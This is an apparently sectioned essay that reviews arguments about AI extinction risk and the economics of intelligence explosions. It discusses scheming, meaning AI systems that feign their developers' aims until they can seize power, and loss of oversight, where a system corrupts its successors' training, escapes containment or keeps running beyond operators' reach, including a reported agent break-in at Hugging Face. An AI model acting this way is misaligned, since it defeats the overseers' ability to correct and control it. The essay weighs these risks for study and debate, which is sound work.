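According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the book argues that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they become more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution, which Krakovna also uses. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants and gave us a taste for sugar as a result, but we now satisfy that taste in ways that do nothing for our descendants.

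If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, premise 3 is false in the sense that matters, because we would know the outcome. The danger would come from what we know, so they don't need premise 4.

The critics complain that the book contains no theory that data could refute. This is fair about the prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to report the result. It is less fair about the claim that training produces alien preferences, because researchers can look for such preferences in existing systems. Still, a forecast that Kasparov will win a chess game can draw on his past games, while the prediction of extinction has no such record and depends on an argument about which goals training produces.

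### How the answer depends on what we count

People often argue that a new mind will probably have a bad goal because many more possible goals are bad for people than good for them. But there are different ways to count the possibilities, and they can give very different answers.

Suppose people will either fare well or fare badly. If we know nothing else and treat the two possibilities as equally likely, the chance that people fare well is one half. If we split "badly" into "people suffer" and "people die out" and treat all three possibilities as equally likely, the chance falls to one third.

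Suppose instead that we count the conditions people need, such as breathable air and fertile soil. If there are twenty, and a powerful system with an unknown goal is equally likely to preserve or ruin each one, independently of the others, the chance that it preserves them all is one half to the twentieth power, or about one in a million. With forty conditions, the chance is about one in a trillion.

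Both calculations start from the same ignorance, but the second treats the twenty conditions as separate coin tosses. If a system that preserved the air would also preserve the soil, because it cared about people or left the planet alone, the twenty tosses would be a single toss, and the answer would go back to one half. To choose between the calculations, we would need to know how a system's goals come about, which is what we were trying to do without.

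*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random from one point on the circle to another is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the two end points at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
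- If we choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and none is the correct one. The question has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen. Similarly, the chance that a "random" superintelligence would be friendly is undefined until someone says how the superintelligence is chosen.

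One reader replied that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possible minds would leave the friendly ones a tiny share, unless we built a preference for friendliness into the division. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs. Yet many animals that intelligent have legs, because natural selection favours them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such counts to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen without a designer. Goals in AI development, like proteins in evolution, are not drawn at random.

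The exchange on LessWrong also shows how little the starting number may matter. The same reader put the odds that a randomly generated superintelligence would be friendly at 1 in 10 to the power of 9999, a figure he admitted he had made up. He then guessed that learning from human text would raise the chance to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. Someone who started at 50% could easily reach a similar final estimate. That estimate depends almost entirely on what training does, so the evidence would have to come from studying training.

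### What training selects

Belrose and Pope (2024) made this objection in detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who studied the possibility of "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until it can gain power. Carlsmith argued that a wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and score well in training, while a system that scored well without scheming would need quite specific goals. On this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

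Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. They took an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Countless rules give the right answer for those 992 pairs and nonsense for the rest, while only one gives the right answer for every pair. Networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they have not seen, although counting rules would lead us to expect them to fail on almost every new sum.

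Tom Goldstein and colleagues have shown that the bad networks exist. By rewarding failure on new examples, they produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. These networks were often very similar internally to the good ones. Ordinary training still avoids them, so it does not choose at random among all the networks that would do well on the training data.

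The parody defeats the simple form of the counting argument, but several readers thought a better form survives. Training seems to favour simple rules, and the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of 992 correct answers followed by nonsense. If we give simple rules more weight in the count, we correctly predict that networks learn to add. The argument then depends on whether goals that are good for people are also simple. One reader thought they are not, since "help people in the way they would want" takes far more information to specify than an arbitrary goal does. He added that any goal could produce perfect behaviour in training if the system understood its situation well enough to pretend.

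Another reader pointed to an experiment that supports Belrose and Pope. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin. A little varied experience was enough to select the intended goal from a huge number of strange alternatives. But this system could not have known that it was in training, and the worry about pretence is about systems that do know.

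Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument does not justify a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming does not provide evidence against it. The rest of their case relies on claims about how networks learn. For example, they argue that networks prefer rules whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They stated these claims briefly and left the detailed defence for later. Even if they are right about scheming, an AI system could still do harm by faithfully following bad instructions.

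### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether a small error in an AI's goals would be a disaster. People's values already differ, and would still differ however long people thought about them. A future controlled by an AI whose values differed from yours no more than your neighbour's do would be no worse for you than one controlled by your neighbour. Incentives can also keep in line those whose values differ by more than this. Even very bad people mostly obey the law because breaking it isn't in their interest, though Grace expects incentives to work for a narrower range of values in more capable beings.

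She also thinks Yudkowsky's example involves the wrong kind of error. Someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. But a system trained on many thousands of photographs almost never produces a face without a nose. If AI learned our values as well as it has learned faces, its errors would be small and spread over the whole, and she can't think of a slight error of that kind that would be catastrophic.

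The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made the related point in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that people who live close together for a long time learn each other's values, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to learn human values too. Krakovna answers that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. People understand what evolution selected them for, but they still eat sugar. Grace accepts an exception of this kind, in which training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values and whose real values could be almost anything. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies to her point by point and argues that AI values could differ from human ones by more than people commonly acknowledge.

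An intelligence explosion adds a difficulty that Grace's comparison with faces does not cover. Each generation of AI would help to train the next, so small errors could accumulate. Suppose each system's values differ from its predecessor's by one unit. After a hundred generations, the typical distance from the original values is about ten units if the errors go in random directions, because they partly cancel, but a hundred if they all go in the same direction. If people could tolerate a distance of twenty, only the second case would put them in serious trouble. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, but checking each generation against the original values, rather than against the previous generation, would help in both.

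### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues name three risks, each of which works through a mechanism that we already partly understand. Their case does not depend on counting goals.

The first is that AI abilities grow faster than society can adapt. Defenders might keep up in purely digital matters, because AI could find and repair software weaknesses as fast as it could exploit them, although organisations can be slow to act on what it finds. Defence is harder when it depends on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one by one.

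For example, suppose a dangerous virus takes two years to design, and a vaccine against it takes one year to design and another year to make and distribute. If work on both starts on the same day, people have the vaccine by the time the virus is ready. Now suppose AI makes all design work ten times faster. The virus is ready in under two and a half months. The vaccine is designed in about five weeks, but making and distributing it still takes a year, so people are unprotected for almost eleven months even though AI sped up both designs equally.

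Unpredictability would make this worse because people could not start early. If they knew which virus was coming, they could stockpile the vaccine, and the year it takes to manufacture would do no harm. Nor can people plan around the order of events if they don't know it. Chan and colleagues worry that AI systems with dangerous biological skills could arrive before good safeguards against their misuse.

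The second route is loss of oversight. As AI systems take over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the skills to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. At the extreme, this could marginalise humanity or drive it extinct.

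Keeping a person formally in charge may not prevent this. Conitzer gives the example of judges who, when deciding on bail, see that a computer has labelled the person "high-risk". He thinks that if experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs, people would find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that assured them its successor was safe. He also does not think people can solve the problem by handing the safety research to AI. The system that took over the research would be the last one people had made safe themselves, so they would need to get that one right.

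Unpredictability here takes away the chance to correct mistakes. An auditor finds fraud by comparing a company's accounts with what she expected to see. If overseers don't know what a well-behaved system would do in a new situation, they can't tell good surprises from bad ones. They could still stop a system whenever it surprised them, but a system that outperforms people will surprise them constantly, and a company racing its competitors would soon become unwilling to keep stopping it.

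The third route is the erosion of checks on power. Courts, elections and rival states can restrain a powerful actor only as long as that actor can't vastly outthink everyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Someone with secret access to the strongest systems could use them to persuade key officials. If machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

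An intelligence explosion could make a lead in AI matter more even if the lead lasted no longer. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that freely available models are about four months behind the best private ones. If that lag stayed at four months while AI progressed ten times faster, the owners of the best models would be ahead by as much progress as now takes forty months. The lag might shrink in an explosion, but it might also grow if companies kept their best systems for themselves.

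Unpredictability does harm here by making governments afraid. A government could wait if it knew its rival's lead was small. But if it can't tell whether that lead is small or about to become decisive, it has a reason to threaten or attack first, as Chan and colleagues warn. Citizens are also worse off when they can't foresee how power will be used. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* compares this with the legal principle that judges should follow precedent, which may prevent some improvements but lets people sign contracts knowing how courts will interpret them.

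Chan and colleagues qualify these concerns. They acknowledge limits on the speed of technology, and note that AI could also speed up safety research, help people find agreement and help institutions respond. They add that no single actor would get far ahead if the technology spread quickly, and that better AI could make the world more stable where defence is easier than attack. They call the impacts uncertain, and claim only that severe ones are plausible enough to deserve urgent attention.

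The routes make a strong case that an explosion could cause serious harm, since the mismatch between viruses and vaccines does not depend on what machines want. They make a weaker case for extinction, which comes only at the end of the second route. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a future in which people survive comfortably but never regain control.

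### The case for benefit

The specific reasons to expect good from an intelligence explosion deserve the same scrutiny. Chan and colleagues think it could bring the benefits of AI years or decades sooner, including medical cures and perhaps ways to manufacture things atom by atom. If a cure would save a million lives a year, having it ten years earlier would save ten million people. Chan and colleagues accept that governments should weigh the lives lost to delay before slowing AI research. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by exempting a favoured company.

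They claim that the explosion would bring these benefits sooner, though they expect AI to help deliver them eventually in any case. Someone who is ill now could live or die depending on the timing. For humanity over the long run, the loss from getting a cure ten years late ends after ten years, while extinction or a permanent loss of control would never end. This comparison favours caution if slower progress would deliver the same benefits more safely, but it favours speed if a slower world faced other disasters that AI could have prevented.

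The benefits would also face some of the same delays as the defences. Anthropic's post on recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer quotes, points out that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Conitzer remarks that this sounds much less dramatic than an outcome beyond human understanding. But if these delays are real, they would not slow good and bad effects equally. Doctors have to test a cure and give it to each patient, whereas a virus or malicious software spreads by itself. In biology at least, a very fast explosion could bring some of its dangers before the benefits meant to make up for them.

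## What mathematical models of the feedback loop show

Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that progress could still slow down, even with machines doing all the work. Whether AI improves AI ever faster, as premise 1 claims, depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists compare the two with an equation.

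### The growth equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from each unit of computing power. The standard model assumes that the speed at which A improves depends on how high A already is:

speed of improvement = k × A^m

The constant k sets the starting speed, and the exponent m sets how strongly efficiency feeds back into its own growth.

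If m is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. AI software has improved in roughly this way under human researchers.

If m is 0.5, doubling A raises the speed by a factor of only 1.4. Efficiency still grows, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

If m is 1.5, doubling A makes it grow 2.8 times as fast, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years, so A becomes infinite on a particular date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. He compares the equation to exponential models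 of a growing population, which can fit well for a long time before overcrowding makes them wrong.

### Where the exponent comes from

The equation is a version of one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work when more of them work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage falls as A rises.

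In Jones's account, technology has kept growing steadily because the number of researchers has kept growing. AI could supply researchers much faster. Once AI systems can do all the research, the number of researchers a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

speed of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

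In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so C is constant. The exponent m is therefore 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Readers of this literature need to be careful with the letter r. Ord uses it for the exponent m, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both numbers are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but they are equal only in special cases. The two are related as follows:

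m = 1 + β × (returns ratio − 1)

With a returns ratio of 1.5, for example, m is 1.5 if β is 1, but 1.25 if β is 0.5.

The returns ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is 1.4, doubling the effort produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many automated researchers. That is more than the original doubling of effort, so progress speeds up. If the ratio is 0.7, the same chips can run only 1.6 times as many, and progress slows.

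### How the timing depends on the exponent

Suppose AI takes over all AI research when software efficiency is tripling every year. Call the yearly growth rate of efficiency the pace of progress. If m is above 1, the pace becomes ten times as high after

0.9 / ((m − 1) × ln 3) years

where ln 3, the natural logarithm of 3, is about 1.1. To see why, consider how long efficiency would take to triple if the current pace continued. At the start this is twelve months. If m is 1.5, it shrinks by about 6.6 months with every year that passes, so after about 1.6 years it is down to 1.2 months. That is a tenth of what it was, so the pace is ten times as high.

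| Exponent m | Change in the pace | Time it takes | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | halves | about 9 years | 1,000 times |
| 1.0 | none | – | – |
| 1.2 | rises tenfold | 4.1 years | 100,000 times |
| 1.5 | rises tenfold | 1.6 years | 100 times |
| 1.9 | rises tenfold | 0.9 years | 13 times |

A small error in m therefore changes the forecast by years, and an error that puts m on the wrong side of 1 turns a forecast of acceleration into one of a slowdown. Nobody knows m to within a few hundredths, which is the precision needed to forecast when the pace will reach tenfold to within a few months.

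The last column shows why the size of an explosion is also hard to predict. At m = 1.2, software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast. If software efficiency could improve only a thousandfold, progress would become about 4 times as fast at m = 1.2, 32 times at m = 1.5 and 500 times at m = 1.9. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 13 factors of ten for that limit, if roughly right, would leave plenty of room for a tenfold speedup in every case.

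### Estimates of the returns ratio

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so economists estimate the returns ratio from past data by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. Chan and colleagues take their central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). These estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

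Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so m is 1.39. The returns ratio is also 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, efficiency is doubling more than ten times as fast as at the start.

That starting speed is a sixfold improvement every year, faster than the tripling in the table. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to 10 times a year for all software improvements together. With m = 1.39, the formula above implies that progress reaches ten times its starting pace in almost six years from the slowest of these starting speeds, and in one year from the fastest.

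The returns ratio is also uncertain. Its 90% credible intervals for the three fields, the ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value under the model, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. In Jones's theory, duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and the returns ratio stayed the same, m would be 1.28 and the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. I would treat the 17 months as an illustration of what the model can produce, not a forecast.

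Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true ratio could be lower or higher. The estimates come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to better software may be due to the chips. The estimates also measure research labour by counting published authors, which misses work in neighbouring fields. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which can be large. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve them.

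Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates how much the pace of software progress varies between fields. The computing power needed to train a system to a given level halved every 16 months in image recognition, every 8 months for language models and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Nearly half of algorithm families across computing have barely improved over several decades. An estimate for language models may therefore not hold if AI research moves to a different kind of system.

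### Whether computing power would run short

The calculation so far assumes that more researchers are always useful, even with a fixed stock of chips. But AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so adding many more of them without adding chips may not speed up progress much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon have to wait for experiments, so an explosion would require a negative β. That would mean ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

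"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates σ, a measure of how easily AI companies can substitute between research labor and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.6 suggested that an explosion was possible.

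Whitfill and Wu then made a different assumption, that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest current training run. Those runs had grown so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

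Both estimates use only 27 observations and a lot of guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power on research as on training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year went on experiments. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both values of σ could be wrong.

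The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and that more research might improve the method. Forethought adds that better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. That helps less if experiments have to match the largest models, because companies can use the same algorithms to train more powerful models on the same chips, and the experiments would then have to match those models.

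Some improvements may also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless without a bigger training run, and AI progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs were growing at the time. If so, they might find different ones when chips were scarce.

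A shortage of computing power might come too late to prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which σ, a measure of how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, is about 0.83, slightly below the neutral value of 1. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30 times. But at 30 times today's pace, ten years of progress would take four months.

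The figure of 30 also depends on the assumption that researchers and computing power are about equally scarce today. If the same assumption were made for a company with all of today's chips and a single researcher, the formula would imply that hiring thousands more researchers could never speed the company up more than 30 times. That limit seems too low, so the formula may also underestimate what better researchers could do for today's companies.

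### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes one week, and AI can't make it more than ten times faster until it can help with the remaining work.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI works on the easy parts and then stalls. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a related model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which an AI agent is like a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. It may find apples that people missed, but it can't reach the higher ones until somebody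 builds a taller robot. In this model, running more copies of the same agent soon yields very little.

Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how much the tasks it can't do slow down the research. There is little data on which tasks those would be in AI research. A 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors, cited by Chan and colleagues, shows that an intelligence explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if AI takes over software and hardware research fast enough. AI then learns to do each task that becomes a bottleneck before that task can delay the research for long.

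### Work that has to happen in order

Some research takes time because each step depends on the result of the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to try out improvements, see what happened and try again. Jones's equation has no such limit, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time.

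Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as people find better ways to divide and coordinate research. A company that learns to run large teams of AI agents has raised its limit. The outcome of full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
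- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this, so even a reliable estimate that the returns ratio is above 1 would not settle whether an explosion would follow.

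### Ord's theorem on generation time

Ord's paper concerns the shortest possible time between one improvement and the next. The standard equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce another. But a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle of the loop the "generation time". It ranges from months for a new leading model to seconds for a change to the software around an existing one.

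In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a feedback loop in which each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. Computers were then doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems did the work of designing faster computers, each doubling would also double the speed of the designers, so the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, so in this model computers would become infinitely fast after 4 years.

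Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the quantity being improved must grow without limit over those rounds. The size of each improvement matters little. If every round takes three months, only four rounds fit in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large they are. But if the rounds shrink quickly enough, adding the same small amount each time is enough to reach infinity.

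For example, if each round adds the square of current efficiency, efficiency grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite after any number of rounds. The continuous version of the same rule, the growth equation with m = 2, reaches infinity in the time one round takes.

Generation times probably could not shrink to nothing, because some training, testing or manufacturing always has to happen. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a month, the first five would take just under four years in total. After that, speed would double every month, or rise about 4,000-fold each year, for as long as there was room to improve, but it would never reach infinity.

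In Ord's analysis, the default is growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. It needs only improvements that get proportionally larger from round to round, while reaching infinity also needs rounds that get shorter without limit. The standard equation does not allow faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite, since every m above 1 leads to infinity. Ord thinks a realistic intelligence explosion might start at today's exponential pace and accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds stopped getting shorter, and eventually level off as the room for improvement ran out.

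This makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but this would not show that a blow-up was coming. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a coming blow-up. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

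Neither Premise 1 nor the danger depends on a blow-up, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The models above mostly describe what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when people still do part of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in staff or chips. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a blow-up to infinity, which is much narrower than Chan and colleagues' definition.)

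They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. For the loop to sustain itself, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

returns ratio × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

One estimate puts the returns ratio at about 1, because software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

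To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When the earlier model was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, it was about 4% per point.

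Cunningham and colleagues present this as a rough calculation, and it is sensitive to the returns ratio. With Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself if the engineers' fourfold figure were right. The comparison is imprecise because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. Still, the evidence favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop did not yet sustain itself. They expect the gain per point to rise, because recent improvements in AI have helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

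The result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' projection of a tenfold pace, because a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself while people still do much of the work can become strong enough once AI does nearly all of it.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these frictions together to argue against the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this claim requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that such growth is so unusual that the claim's defenders need very strong evidence for it. He argues that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who defended versions of the claim, did not provide that evidence.

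Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A single component that nobody can improve may hold back a whole system. Chips run into physical limits, and building more of them takes money and energy. He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power accompanied roughly linear growth in playing strength.

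Computer chips are an example of ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth equation accounts for these diminishing returns through β, and whether progress accelerates depends on how growth in results compares with growth in research. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled around twenty times, while research effort doubled about four times. This implies a returns ratio of nearly 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. The figure shows that progress can accelerate even when ideas become much harder to find, but it is not a forecast for AI software, because chip research also needs expensive equipment that intelligent machines alone could not supply.

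The argument from chess depends on how ability is measured. On the Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that a program gaining 100 points every year is improving steadily in points but exponentially in odds, and it is not clear which is the better measure of ability. This weakens both Thorstad's claim that the gains have been modest and any claim that AI progress is speeding up on one chosen scale. Ord finds that the condition for a blow-up is the same on both scales, since if a number grows to infinity, its logarithm does too.

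Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer. The evidence on computing power is mixed, nobody has good data on tasks that resist automation, and his point about the burden of proof is reasonable. But he was arguing against an explosion much more extreme than Chan and colleagues' definition requires. An explosion in their sense could begin and end long before any system was orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. Someone could accept all his reasons for expecting growth to slow eventually and still expect a few very fast years first.

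### What the equations leave out

In most of these models, A measures how efficiently a company can run AI researchers of a given ability. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. If software became a thousand times more efficient, a company could run a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher. Those copies might be less useful than one much more intelligent researcher, but the equation can't be used to compare the two. Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

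Faster progress in AI research need not mean faster progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Software engineers can test in minutes whether a program runs faster, and AI learns quickly from such clear results. Testing a business strategy or a new drug takes much longer. The feedback loop could therefore improve narrow abilities at an accelerating rate while broad abilities improved slowly.

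Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system could do every task of the kind METR tests, without fail. The system might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

None of these equations includes the AI systems' goals or behavior, so the same curve could describe a company whose AI researchers report every mistake they notice and one whose AI researchers hide them. The models therefore provide evidence about premise 1 and, to a limited extent, about unpredictable timing, but very little about premise 3, which is about outcomes. A company that knew m exactly might be able to forecast when its software would be a thousand times more efficient, but it could not use m to determine whether it could still switch the software off.

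## What economic models say about the spread through science and the economy

The models of the feedback loop cover only AI companies and their software, but premise 2 also claims that the result would spread through science and the economy. Economists who have modelled this spread disagree widely. In one model, growth explodes once AI does 13% of the tasks that people now do. In another, total output would rise by less than a fifth even if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well. Most of the gap comes from whether a model assumes that plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another.

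### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first moon landing then comes in mid-1929, and the first atomic test follows the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum.

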